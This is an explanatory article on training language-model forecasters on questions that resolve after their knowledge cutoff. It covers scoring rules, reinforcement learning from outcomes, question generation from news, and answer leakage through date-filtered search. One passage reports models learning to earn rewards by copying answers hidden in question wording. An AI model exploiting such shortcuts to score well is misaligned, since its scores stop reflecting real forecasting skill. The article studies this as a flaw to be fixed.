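# Training AI Forecasters on Questions That Resolve After the Model's Knowledge Cutoff

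## What is being trained and how a forecast is scored

A language-model forecaster reads a question about an event whose outcome is still open, along with some recent news, and gives a probability. Researchers call this judgmental forecasting, after the human practice of weighing evidence case by case. Statistical forecasting instead extrapolates from a long series of past numbers and works best where data are plentiful. Judgmental questions are about elections, wars, court rulings or product launches, and most have a yes-or-no answer. People have competed at answering them for years, in tournaments and on prediction markets.

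Developers train a language model on a large body of text that ends at some date, called the model's knowledge cutoff. A model with a cutoff in June 2024 has not seen the result of the November 2024 US election, although that result is now known. The forecasting company Mantic used this gap to train a model on about 10,000 questions about events between August 2024 and December 2025. Mantic's guest post for Thinking Machines, *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, describes the answers as "known to us but not to the model". Human forecasters cannot practice this way because they cannot set aside what they remember. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) gives the example that nobody who remembers the end of the Soviet Union can estimate, without hindsight, how likely it looked in 1980.

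A backtest is one of two ways to train on questions that resolve after the model's knowledge cutoff. It takes questions that have already resolved, sets a forecast date before each outcome, and gives the forecaster only information from before that date. Thousands of answers are already available, so training does not have to wait for events. The risk is leakage, where later information reaches the forecaster anyway, for instance through a misdated news article.

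Live questions remove most of that danger, because nobody knows the answer when the model makes its forecast. Epoch AI gives this reason for saying that ForecastBench, a continuously updated test from the Forecasting Research Institute, carries no risk of contamination from training data. But researchers have to wait for live questions to resolve, so they use them mainly for testing. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that also trains on them. The system generates about 2,000 questions a day, stores the model's forecasts, and updates the model as the outcomes come in.

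### One question from wording to resolution

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a typical question from a forecasting platform: "Will Starship achieve liftoff before Monday, May 1st, 2023?" The question comes with a short background, which explains that SpaceX received its launch license on April 14 and called off an attempt on April 17 because of a frozen valve. For the question to resolve as yes, the rocket had to leave the launchpad intact and under its own power before 11:59 pm Eastern time on April 30. An explosion on the pad would have counted as no. The question opened on April 17, was due to close on April 30, and resolved as yes on April 20.

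A forecast on this question means little without its date, because the available evidence changed between April 18 and April 20. Halawi and colleagues simulate up to five forecast dates per question, closer together near the opening, and for each date their system searches a news archive for articles published up to that day. For the Starship question, their formula gives dates about 1.6, 2.7, 4.4, 7.3 and 12 days after the opening. Starship launched on the third day, so only the first two dates remain.

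The forecast date can fall long after the model's knowledge cutoff, so the model has to learn about the intervening events from news articles. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the full prompt for a question on whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a formal ceasefire before March 1, 2026. The forecast date is December 3, 2025. The prompt includes the question and its criteria, followed by summaries of ten news articles, the latest from December 2. The instructions say that the question may postdate the model's knowledge and that the model should rely on the articles for the state of the world. The model then writes out its reasoning and ends with a probability between 0 and 1.

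In most of this work, training changes only how a model turns evidence into a probability. Mantic, for example, has search agents research each question once, before training starts, and stores the result as a fixed text. Training then updates only the model that reads this text.

### The Brier score and the log score

Suppose a model gives Starship a probability of 0.7. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

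Brier score = (p − y)²

Starship lifted off, so the forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the rocket had stayed on the ground until May, the same forecast would have scored 0.7² = 0.49. Lower scores are better, and researchers report the average over many questions.

Why should a forecaster who believes 0.7 also say 0.7? Call the belief q and the reported number p. With probability q the event happens and the cost is (1 − p)²; otherwise the cost is p². The expected cost is therefore

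q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) measures how uncertain the event is, and the forecaster's report cannot change it. The other term, (p − q)², is zero when the report p equals the belief q and grows with the distance between them. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. This reasoning assumes that the forecast does not influence the event, which is not true of some published forecasts.

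Some scores that look sensible are not proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of the squared difference, a forecaster who believed the probability was 0.7 would expect a penalty of 0.42 for forecasting 0.7 but only 0.30 for forecasting 1. Training on this penalty would push a model's forecasts toward 0 and 1.

The log score is the other common choice. It is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, which is ln p after a yes and ln(1 − p) after a no. A perfect score is zero, and all other scores are negative. The forecast of 0.7 scores −0.36 if Starship flies and −1.20 if it does not. The table shows both scores for a forecaster whose real belief is 0.7.

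| Reported probability | Brier score if yes | Brier score if no | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.250 | −0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.210 | −0.611 |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.250 | −0.765 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.294 | −1.389 |

Both columns of expected scores are best at 0.70, but the two scores penalize overconfidence differently. The Brier score is never worse than 1, whereas the log score has no lower limit, so a forecast of 0 for something that then happens scores minus infinity. Turtel and colleagues avoid this by moving every forecast into the range from 0.001 to 0.999, so the worst possible log score is about −6.9.

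### What counts as a good score

A Brier score of 0.19 is hard to interpret without knowing what a forecaster with no skill would score on the same questions. Answering 0.5 every time scores exactly 0.25, whatever the outcomes. A forecaster could instead look up how often questions of this kind resolve yes and give that base rate, b, every time. Setting both p and q to b in the formula above gives a score of b(1 − b).

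A constant forecast equal to the share of questions that resolve yes is often much harder to beat than a constant forecast of 0.5, which always scores 0.25. In the test set of the scoring-rule study by Turtel and colleagues, 28.5% of the questions resolved yes, so a constant forecast of 0.285 scores 0.204. Their untrained model, the open-weight GPT-OSS-120b, scored 0.186, and the version they trained with the Brier score as its reward scored 0.165. The untrained model looks fairly competent compared with 0.25, but it beat the 0.204 baseline by only 0.018, and training raised that margin to 0.039. If only one question in ten resolved yes, the constant forecast would score 0.09, and a model that scored 0.12 would do worse than that baseline. Brier scores from different sets of questions therefore can't be compared directly.

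The same caution applies to other scales. Mantic reports a log score rescaled so that always forecasting 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Its training raised GPT-OSS-120b's score from 38.6 to 45.8. But a constant forecast of 18.8%, the share of equivalent questions in the previous tournament that resolved yes, scores 22.3, more than half of the model's score before that training.

The constant forecast also shows that a single score combines two separate abilities, calibration and telling events that will happen from those that won't. A forecaster is calibrated when stated probabilities match frequencies, so about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should happen. Somebody who says 28.5% every time, on a set where 28.5% of the answers are yes, is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell any question from another. A forecaster who gives 60% to every event that happens and 40% to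 every event that does not sorts the questions perfectly but is poorly calibrated, because everything given 60% happens.

Researchers measure calibration separately from the ability to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. To compute expected calibration error, they sort forecasts into bins, usually ten, and average the gap in each bin between the mean forecast and the share of events that happened, giving more weight to bins with more forecasts. A common measure of the second ability is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen question that resolved yes received a higher probability than a randomly chosen question that resolved no. The AUC is 0.5 for a constant forecast and 1 for a perfect ordering.

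In the scoring-rule study, training with the Brier reward roughly halved the calibration error, from 0.110 to 0.057, but raised the AUC only from 0.725 to 0.751. Much of what the model learned was therefore how to use the probability scale, and it improved less at telling which events would happen. This is a more modest achievement than the drop in the Brier score might suggest, but it is still useful, because anyone who acts on a forecast needs its probabilities to match how often events happen.

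### Learning from outcomes

Reinforcement learning uses these scores to train the model. The model attempts the same question several times, and because its output is partly random, the attempts (rollouts) differ in reasoning and final probability. Suppose four rollouts on the Starship question end at 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. If the launch happens, their Brier scores are 0.36, 0.16, 0.09 and 0.01, where lower is better, and the average is 0.155. The update makes the text of the rollouts at 0.7 and 0.9 more probable, because they beat the average, and the text of the other two less probable. If the launch slips, the rollout at 0.4 is reinforced the most. The model therefore learns very little from a single question, and may well learn the wrong thing. Over thousands of questions, though, the luck tends to cancel out, and reasoning that leads to well-judged probabilities becomes more common without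 anyone having to grade the reasoning itself. GRPO, the method used in many of these experiments, is a version of this comparison within a group.

Zou and colleagues laid the groundwork for this method in 2022 with Autocast, a collection of 6,707 questions from three forecasting tournaments and more than 200 gigabytes of news. The news was sorted by date so that a model could read only what had appeared before each forecast. They fine-tuned models on past questions, and the best reached 65% accuracy on true-or-false questions, where guessing gives 50%. The crowd forecast, which combines the human participants' forecasts, reached 92%. That figure uses the crowd's last forecast before a question closed, when much of the uncertainty had often gone.

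Two years later, Halawi and colleagues used outcomes to choose examples for a model to imitate. Their system wrote 73,632 pieces of reasoning on resolved questions. They kept the 13,253 whose forecasts had a better Brier score than the crowd's and were within 0.15 of the crowd's forecast, a limit meant to exclude overconfident forecasts that happened to be right. They then fine-tuned GPT-4 on the 6,000 most recent. The full system scored 0.179 on later questions, against 0.149 for the crowd. Fine-tuning improved the score only slightly, from 0.186. Without fine-tuning or news search, the system scored 0.206.

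From 2025, researchers used outcomes more directly in training. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) had two small models write a pair of forecasts on each of 9,427 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, then trained them to prefer whichever forecast was closer to the outcome. The Brier score of one model, Phi-4, fell from 0.221 to 0.200. A control version, trained on pairs in which the preferred forecast was chosen at random, reached 0.214, so about a third of the improvement did not come from the outcomes. The other model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, improved with the real training but not with the control.

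However, ranking records only which forecast was closer, not by how much. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, the higher forecast wins seven times in ten, no matter how extreme it is, so ranking could reward overconfidence. The results are consistent with this. The DeepSeek model's forecasts became very accurate more often, but the share of bad misses also rose, from 7.5% to 8.5%.

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) used the Brier score itself as the reward, which restores the heavy penalty for a confident miss. Its best system combined seven forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter model and scored 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model, 0.202 for OpenAI's far larger o1, and 0.151 for Polymarket's own prices. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) then trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3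 with the log score and tested it on 293 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. The model's Brier score improved by 27%, from 0.247 to 0.179, but the starting score was hardly better than the model would have got by answering 0.5 to every question.

By late 2026, AI forecasters were roughly level with skilled humans on ordinary questions. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported the first AI victory in the seasonal Metaculus Cup. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found a team of professionals ahead of the ten best bots, but the difference was not statistically significant. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers AI's ability still unproven on several kinds of questions, including conditional questions, which ask how likely an outcome is if some other event happens.

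## Making training questions and settling their answers

Training on outcomes requires thousands of questions that resolve after the model's knowledge cutoff and before the training run begins. Some developers collect them from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, where people have already written the questions and settled the answers. Others have a language model write them from dated news articles, which produces far more questions but also more faulty ones.

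Market questions usually come with careful resolution criteria and a crowd forecast for comparison, but good ones are scarce. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that on Manifold, a play-money market where anyone can post a question, more than half of the questions resolving each month from July 2024 had fewer than 12 forecasters. Some were personal, such as "Will I lift weights today?" Developers often discard questions with few forecasters, but this also removes sensible ones, especially those that resolve quickly. The topics are also unbalanced. Polymarket leans toward cryptocurrency prices and sports, Metaculus leans toward technology, and all the platforms have many questions about US politics.

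Most market questions also have a yes-or-no answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* that bad reasoning has an even chance of getting such a question right, and that training reinforces the bad reasoning when this happens. A question that starts with "who" or "which" is much harder to get right by luck.

### From a news article to a training question

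Chandak and colleagues generated such questions automatically and published about 52,000 of them as a training set called OpenForesight. They started with 248,321 English-language articles that Forbes, CNN, the Hindustan Times, Deutsche Welle and the Irish Times published between June 2023 and April 2025. The articles came from Common Crawl News, an archive of monthly snapshots, so they did not include later edits to the web pages.

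The model DeepSeek-v3 read each article and wrote three questions about it. Every question had a short background, resolution criteria with a date, and an answer, usually one to three words long, copied from the article. A typical question asked who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by July 17, 2025, and the answer was Yulia Svyrydenko.

A different model, Llama-4-Maverick, then checked each question against its article. It kept a question only if the article supported the answer, the question was worded as being about the future, and the answer was definite by the day the article was published. About 60% of the questions failed, most often because the article did not clearly settle them. When several questions from one article passed, the model kept only the best one to avoid near-duplicates.

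Over 40% of the selected questions contained the answer, although the instructions to DeepSeek-v3 had forbidden this. Chandak and colleagues used Llama-4-Maverick to replace the telltale words with vaguer ones or reject the question, which dealt with about 90% of these cases. They removed the rest with a simple text search. Finally, they dropped questions with numeric answers and questions that resolved before 2024.

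| Stage | Questions left | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates written from the articles | 744,963 | 100% |
| Checked against the article | 295,274 | 40% |
| Best question from each article | 157,260 | 21% |
| Answer removed from the wording | 150,500 | 20% |
| Numeric answers dropped | 62,279 | 8% |
| Resolved in 2024 or later | 52,183 | 7% |

Removing questions with numeric answers eliminated more than half of those left at that stage. This was a choice of format, and *QuantSightBench* (2026) adapts the same pipeline to keep only numeric questions, for a test of 1,000. To check the final set, Chandak and colleagues gave another model, Qwen3-32B, each question with its source article, and it answered 95% correctly. The whole training set cost about $2,200 to make, or roughly four cents a question.

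Free-text answers need a grader that can recognize "Geoffrey Hinton" and "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" as the same person. During training, a small model, Qwen3-4B, compared each answer with the correct one. For the final tests, Chandak and colleagues switched to Llama-4-Scout so that a forecaster would not benefit from having learned to exploit the first grader's quirks. The two graders agreed on about 97% of answers. When the researchers graded the answers to 207 questions themselves, they agreed with the two models more than 95% of the time.

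A question's resolution date is harder to get right than its answer, because a newspaper may report an event weeks after the outcome became public. For their test questions, Chandak and colleagues had a model search the web for the earliest date on which each answer was available. Only about 70% of the original dates were within a month of the date the model found. Their forecaster uses news published up to one month before the stated resolution date, so for the other 30% of questions, that news could have contained the answer. They corrected the dates in the test set but not in the training set, where the extra searches would have cost too much.

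*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026), a later project by some of the same researchers, moved every resolution date to the earliest day on which someone could have inferred the answer with certainty. One rejected question asked which country a regional health body would review alongside the United States at a meeting about measles on April 13, 2026. The body named Mexico in January, but a model with web search concluded that the answer had been clear since November 11, 2025. By then, Canada had just lost its measles-free status, and only the United States and Mexico were still approaching the limit for losing theirs. *FutureSim* also removed questions that models could answer confidently from news up to June 2025, and questions that models still got wrong with full web access in April 2026, since the recorded answer might be faulty. More than 10,000 Al Jazeera articles yielded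 330 questions. At that rate, the OpenForesight articles would have produced about 8,000 instead of 52,000, a reduction that may be too large for a training set.

News is also skewed toward certain subjects. Of those 330 questions, 74% are about international politics, war or sports, while technology, business, health, climate, science and several other subjects together make up less than 8%.

### Training on uncurated questions

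To test whether filtering helped, Chandak and colleagues trained the same model, Qwen3-8B, on three versions of the data with identical settings. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions generated by DeepSeek-v3 made the model a worse forecaster than before. Training on another 30,000 questions, with wording that gave away the answer removed but no other filtering, improved it. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions gave higher accuracy and a better Brier score than either, in a third of the training steps.

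They attribute the first result to shortcut learning. If the answer is often somewhere in the question, the model learns to earn rewards by repeating a likely name from the text, which fails on clean questions. *Curating the Future*, the 2026 conference version of the paper, gives the same explanation. The experiment does not test this directly, but removing the giveaways was enough to turn a loss into a gain, which is good evidence for it. More data still helps once the questions are clean, as a Llama model kept improving when trained on larger parts of OpenForesight. Training on the full set produced OpenForecaster-8B, which rivals much larger models.

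The format of the questions also matters. In another comparison, Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 20,000 yes-or-no questions from Manifold, on 20,000 free-text questions, or on 10,000 of each. They scored free-text forecasts with a version of the Brier score in which higher is better and a forecaster with no confidence in its answer gets zero. The model began at −0.009 and reached 0.086 with free-text training, 0.065 with the mixture and 0.004 with yes-or-no training. On yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, the mixture helped but free-text training alone did not. The Manifold questions went back five years, so the model may have already known many of the answers, which weakens the comparison. Chandak and colleagues used a mixture for the final model, adding 2,000 Metaculus questions to OpenForesight.

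### How a question gives away its own answer

A text search finds an answer that appears word for word, but it misses hints. Chandak and colleagues describe a question about who would give Harvard one week to hand over records on its exchange visitors. Before training, the model answered Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, because articles the model had read said she had set Harvard a similar deadline. Late in training, it correctly answered Marco Rubio. Its reasoning cited the question's background, which mentioned directives from the Secretary of State, the office Rubio held. The model had read the question more carefully, but that shows little forecasting skill. The question also revealed that someone would set a one-week deadline, since nobody would have asked about it beforehand.

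A question's inclusion in a backtest can reveal its answer. Paleka and colleagues compare this to a time traveler from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040 and can already grade the answer. The answer must be yes, because a no would not be certain until 2040. For the same reason, a backtest in 2025 should not use the 2021 question "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the only answer that could have been settled by 2025 is no.

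Real test sets contain such questions. Halawi and colleagues tested their system on questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?", which could only have resolved yes that early. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the dataset and at least 10% of another benchmark, PROPHET. The remedy is to keep a question only if every possible answer could have been settled by the time of the test. An earlier paper, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024), did this by using only market questions whose scheduled and actual resolution dates both fell between May 1 and August 15, 2024. That left just over 500 questions, of which 242 passed a further quality check.

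Questions written from news have a related problem, because newspapers report what happened and rarely what did not. One dataset includes a question about whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. A sensible forecaster in October would have put the chance near zero, but one that knew the question came from a news article would correctly say yes. The bias also keeps some fair questions from being written. Newspapers write less about a company after it shuts down, so a model that writes questions from later news is unlikely to write one about the company's revenue that year, even though the question would have been fair beforehand.

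To measure how accurate a model can be using only such shortcuts, Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on the questions alone. The model could not have known the outcomes and was too weak for real forecasting. On the four-option questions in the dataset with the Detroit example, it reached up to 80% accuracy, where guessing gives 25%. When they rebuilt the dataset with a newer model and better instructions, the small model's accuracy fell to 55%. On yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and Manifold, where guessing gives 50%, it reached only 55% and 59%.

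One partial fix, used in the 2024 paper, is to have a model change the people or places in each question so that many of the new versions resolve as no, but the questions can remain oddly specific. Free-text questions avoid the tilt toward yes because they have no yes to guess, but they still reveal that something happened. A forecaster can infer from the question about Ukraine's prime minister that the country will have a new one by July 17.

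### Writing the question before the outcome

A cleaner approach is to write questions without information about their outcomes. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues freeze a news archive at a chosen date and generate yes-or-no questions from what it contains up to then. A second model, the resolver, later looks up what happened, using sources from after that date that the forecaster is never given. The resolver, Gemini-2.5-Flash, stays fixed during training. It can make mistakes, but it is not given the forecasts, so the forecaster cannot learn to influence its answers with persuasive arguments.

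This method produced 5,620 questions, 5,120 for training and 500 for testing. On the test questions, training lowered Qwen3-32B's Brier score from 0.243 to 0.198 and its calibration error from 0.173 to 0.060. The starting Brier score was again hardly better than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 0.5 would get. The untrained Qwen3-235B, about seven times larger, scored 0.226. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained Qwen3-32B did not help (it scored 0.248), so the improvement did not come from averaging out random variation. The study did not compare these questions with ones written after the event, so it cannot show how much of the gain comes from separating the two roles.

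Some selection remains even here, because Turtel and colleagues discard any question that the resolver cannot settle with high confidence. News outlets usually report an event that happens but often publish nothing when it doesn't, so the correct answer to most of the discarded questions may be no.

Hindsight can't affect questions whose outcomes are still unknown. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) generated questions in late September and early October 2025 about events between October 15 and December 31. They gave AI agents 2,500 starting texts, mostly news articles, and let them search the web. Without a search, the models tended to write outdated questions, such as whether a space mission would fly in 2025 when it had already been postponed to 2026. The agents drafted 14,073 questions, and other agents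 rated each one for quality, ambiguity and whether an agent would be able to look up the answer. Keeping only the questions with the top rating on all three and removing duplicates left 1,499.

Three months later, three agents running Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answers, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave a further opinion on the 131 questions where they disagreed. About 29% of the questions resolved as yes, close to the usual share on Metaculus, so they lack the tilt toward yes that comes from writing questions after the event. Stronger models also did better. Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134, compared with 0.179 for the older, smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 0.207 for always predicting the base rate.

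An expert checked 100 of the answers by hand, spending an average of 13 minutes on each, and found four errors. Two answers were wrong, and two questions should have been annulled because their source had not published the data. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their questions need annulling, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. But their estimate is based on three cases, and its 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, which includes the Metaculus rate. Outside forecasters who read a sample of 149 questions rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. The automatically generated questions are probably about as sound as human-written ones, but there is little evidence that they are better.

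The hardest questions to settle were about obscure things that did not happen. One asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list by the end of the year. The Gemini agents found no reports of it and got the answer wrong, because the evidence was in a database they would have had to search. A lack of news coverage is good evidence that the United States has not attacked Greenland, but weak evidence that the Treasury has not added names to a sanctions list.

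Wrong answers also distort what a model learns. Suppose the resolver reverses a share e of all answers at random, which is the simple case that Paleka and colleagues analyze in their 2025 paper. An event with probability p then shows up in the data as a yes with probability

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e.

When some recorded answers are wrong, a proper scoring rule rewards the model for matching the probability that the recorded answer is yes, rather than the event's true probability. If 5% of answers are wrong, the best forecast for an event with a true probability of 0.70 is 0.68, which is a small error. For an event with a true probability of 0.99, the best forecast is 0.94, so the model learns to be underconfident about nearly certain events. With 2% wrong answers, as in the sample that the expert checked, the best forecast for the same event is 0.97.

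Some developers now write questions continuously. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects news from 125 websites every day and generates questions that resolve the next day. The system checks the dates, removes duplicates and looks for conflicts between questions, and an AI agent fetches each answer once the event is over. The answers arrive quickly, but a one-day horizon leaves out most questions people want forecasts for.

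### Splitting the questions by date

Developers have to set some of their questions aside for testing. Choosing these at random, as developers do in most of machine learning, would put some training events later than the test events, so the model would learn news from after the forecast date. For example, a model that has learned who won an election has also learned something about who won the primaries, even if its training set had no questions about them. A good score on questions about the primaries would then partly measure memory.

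Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a worked example for the company's model-training service Tinker, splits 869 prediction-market events at October 20, 2025. The 613 events that closed before that date form the training set, and the 207 that first appeared in the data on or after it form the validation set. The recipe drops the other 49, which were open across the boundary. Training on a market that opened in September and closed in November would give the model information from November, which it shouldn't have when answering the validation questions with forecast dates in October.

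One event can include several markets. A soccer match between Paris Saint-Germain and Real Madrid has three, one for each team and one for a tie. If the market on Paris were in the training set and the market on Madrid in the validation set, the model could work out the second answer from the first. The recipe therefore keeps all markets from an event in the same set. It also uses only the earliest record of each market, when the least information was available, and leaves out the market's price.

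The recipe trims the 3,587 questions in the 613 training events to 1,024, and the 1,180 questions in the 207 validation events to 256. The reward is one minus the Brier score.

| Forecaster | Before training | After 128 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.7500 | – |
| Always the share of yes answers in the training set | 0.7709 | – |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.7998 | 0.8294 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.7952 | 0.8475 |

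The untrained models earned a reward of about 0.80, only 0.02 to 0.03 above a constant forecast. Training doubled that margin for Qwen and tripled it for GLM. Progress was uneven. GLM reached 0.8254 after 16 steps but had fallen back to 0.8058 after 48. Small differences between these scores mean little because there were only 256 validation questions, many about the same events.

*Future-as-Label* separates its training and test periods less strictly. Its training forecasts run to January 30, 2025, and its test forecasts start on February 1. Some questions resolve several weeks after the forecast is made, so a few of the training outcomes may date from February, after the test period began. The effect is probably small, but dropping training questions that resolve after the test period starts, as the Tinker recipe does, would have ruled it out.

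Even with a clean split, later events can leak into earlier questions within the training set. Each update teaches the model a little more about the period, which may help it with the next question. Sorting the questions by date ensures that the model has only learned about earlier events, but Paleka and colleagues object that it then practices only short-range forecasts, since it always knows what happened up to the day before. The order may not matter much in practice, as Chandak and colleagues tried both sorted and shuffled questions and saw no notable difference on later validation questions.

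The dates also limit how long a dataset stays useful. OpenForesight ends in April 2025, so a model with a later knowledge cutoff may have been trained on all of its answers. To train a newer model, developers have to run the pipeline again on newer articles. They also have a shorter period of articles to draw on, because the gap between a model's knowledge cutoff and its release has been shrinking.

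## Keeping later information out of the evidence

Even when questions are split by date, a forecaster can still read about the outcome while answering. The easiest safeguard is to search the web with a date filter, which should return only pages older than a chosen day.

The filter relies on a single date for each web address, but the text at that address can change. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Yahoo Finance's page of past prices for Apple shares. The address has an old date, so the page passes the filter, but its table runs up to the day of the search. A forecaster asked for Apple's highest price on some past day can read it there.

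### How often date filters fail

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, using 393 resolved questions from Metaculus tournaments. They set each forecast date to the day the question opened. For each question, a language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries, and Google's date-filtered search returned about 100 different pages. DuckDuckGo gave usable results for 389 of the questions. They audited 38,879 pages from Google and 34,454 from DuckDuckGo.

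The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b then graded every page from 0 to 4. It received the question, the forecast date, the correct answer and the page's text. A page got 0 if it contained no later information, or only irrelevant details such as a copyright year. The table gives the share of questions with at least one page at or above each grade.

| Grade | What the later information does | Google | DuckDuckGo |
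|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or higher | Concerns the topic but would not change a forecast | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| 2 or higher | Gives a weak hint | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| 3 or higher | Supports a strong inference or settles part of the question | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| 4 | Reveals the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Only about a third of the pages contained later information, but a single page can give the forecaster the answer. If each page independently has a 1 in 200 chance of revealing the answer, the chance that at least one of 100 pages reveals it is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%.

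Leaks are more common for older questions, probably because older pages have had more time to pick up updates. On Google, about 46% of pages contained later information when the forecast date was in 2021 or 2022, compared with 27% when it was in 2025. Two people graded 134 of the pages by hand, and the model agreed with them on 76%, counting grades 0 and 1 as the same. Most disagreements were between neighboring grades. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but leaks are clearly common.

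To measure how much leaks help a forecaster, El Lahib and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b answer 93 yes-or-no questions that opened in 2025, after its knowledge cutoff. Its Brier score was 0.108 with leaking pages (those graded 3 or 4, about five per question) and 0.242 with only clean pages (about 74 per question). The clean-page score was almost the same as its score without any pages, 0.244, and barely better than that of a constant forecast of 0.5. With leaking pages the median score was 0.014, so the model was usually almost certain and right, and a minority of bad misses accounted for most of the average.

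These scores show how much a leak can help, but they don't measure how much date-filtered search inflates an ordinary backtest, because El Lahib and colleagues chose only questions with at least one page that revealed the answer. They also gave the forecaster the leaking pages without the dozens of clean ones that would normally surround them. As a rough guide, if leaks improved the Brier score by 0.13 on 41% of questions and had no effect on the rest, the average would improve by about 0.05. That is more than double the 0.021 improvement that GPT-OSS-120b got from training with the Brier reward in the scoring-rule study.

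Another limitation is that the same model, gpt-oss-120b, graded the pages and made the forecasts. If it graded a page as revealing the answer, it was likely to interpret the page the same way when forecasting, even if that interpretation was wrong. A different model might benefit less from the same pages.

A later experiment avoids both limitations. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) recorded what four commercial search services returned for open prediction-market questions in September 2026. After the questions settled, they reran the same queries for 60 of them, with the date filters on three of the services set to the original day. They did not use leaks as a criterion for choosing these 60 questions. The forecaster, Gemini 3.8 Flash, read the search results whether or not a judge had flagged them.

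| Search results | Questions whose answer the results all but stated | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Tavily, recorded before the outcome | 10% | 0.224 |
| Tavily, date-filtered afterwards | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, date-filtered afterwards | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper (Google results), date-filtered afterwards | 43% | 0.194 |

The improvements with Tavily and Exa are statistically significant, but the one with Serper is not. The 10% for the live results consists mostly of facts that were already public and false alarms by the judge. Nearly three-quarters of the questions were about sports and culture. Sports pages may leak more than most, because websites often turn a game preview into a report of the result. Even so, the leaks appeared within weeks, so using only recent questions is not enough protection.

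Exa's filter removed every result that Exa had dated after the forecast date but kept the 61% of results that had no date from Exa. Discarding all undated pages would be safer, but only 37% of the documents in the full live record had a publication date.

### Four ways past a date filter

Later information gets in most directly when an old page is updated. One question in the audit by El Lahib and colleagues asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024, with a forecast date of November 11, 2021. The search returned a missile launch database first published in 2017. Its editors had kept adding launches, so by the time of the audit it covered events through 2023.

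A page can also leak later information when nobody has edited the article. For the same question, the search returned a 2016 article whose text contained nothing from after the forecast date, but a box of related articles beside it mentioned a North Korean launch in December 2023. Websites fill these boxes automatically, and a program that downloads the page collects them along with the article.

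Checking the date printed on a page is not enough to keep out later information, because that date can be wrong. A question from November 2021 asked whether another country would join NATO before 2024. One of the pages retrieved for it was marked as last updated in 2020, but its text mentioned that Finland had joined in 2023. Chai and colleagues describe a search result dated April 2019 that contained box-office results from March 2026.

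In the fourth route, a page suggests the answer by leaving out something that a complete source would have included. One question from October 2021 was whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024. The search returned a CNN timeline of the conflict between the two countries from 1951 to 2025, which listed no such war. A forecaster can infer the answer from this, but a program that looks for sentences stating the answer would miss it. El Lahib and colleagues never scored a page above 3 for this kind of evidence, because even a good timeline can leave something out.

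### Search rankings that reflect later events

Search rankings can reveal later information even when every page is old and unchanged. If a Google search is limited to pages from 2018, Google still ranks them with its current system, which reflects later events. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020, and the top results were about US politics. One explained how the Electoral College works, a topic not widely associated with that date until the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. A search for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 prominently showed results about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic.

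A forecaster could infer from such results that the institute would soon become important, although no page contains later information. Paleka and colleagues present these examples as strong hints, because they cannot rerun Google's 2018 ranking for comparison. They do not measure how much the ranking changes a forecaster's score.

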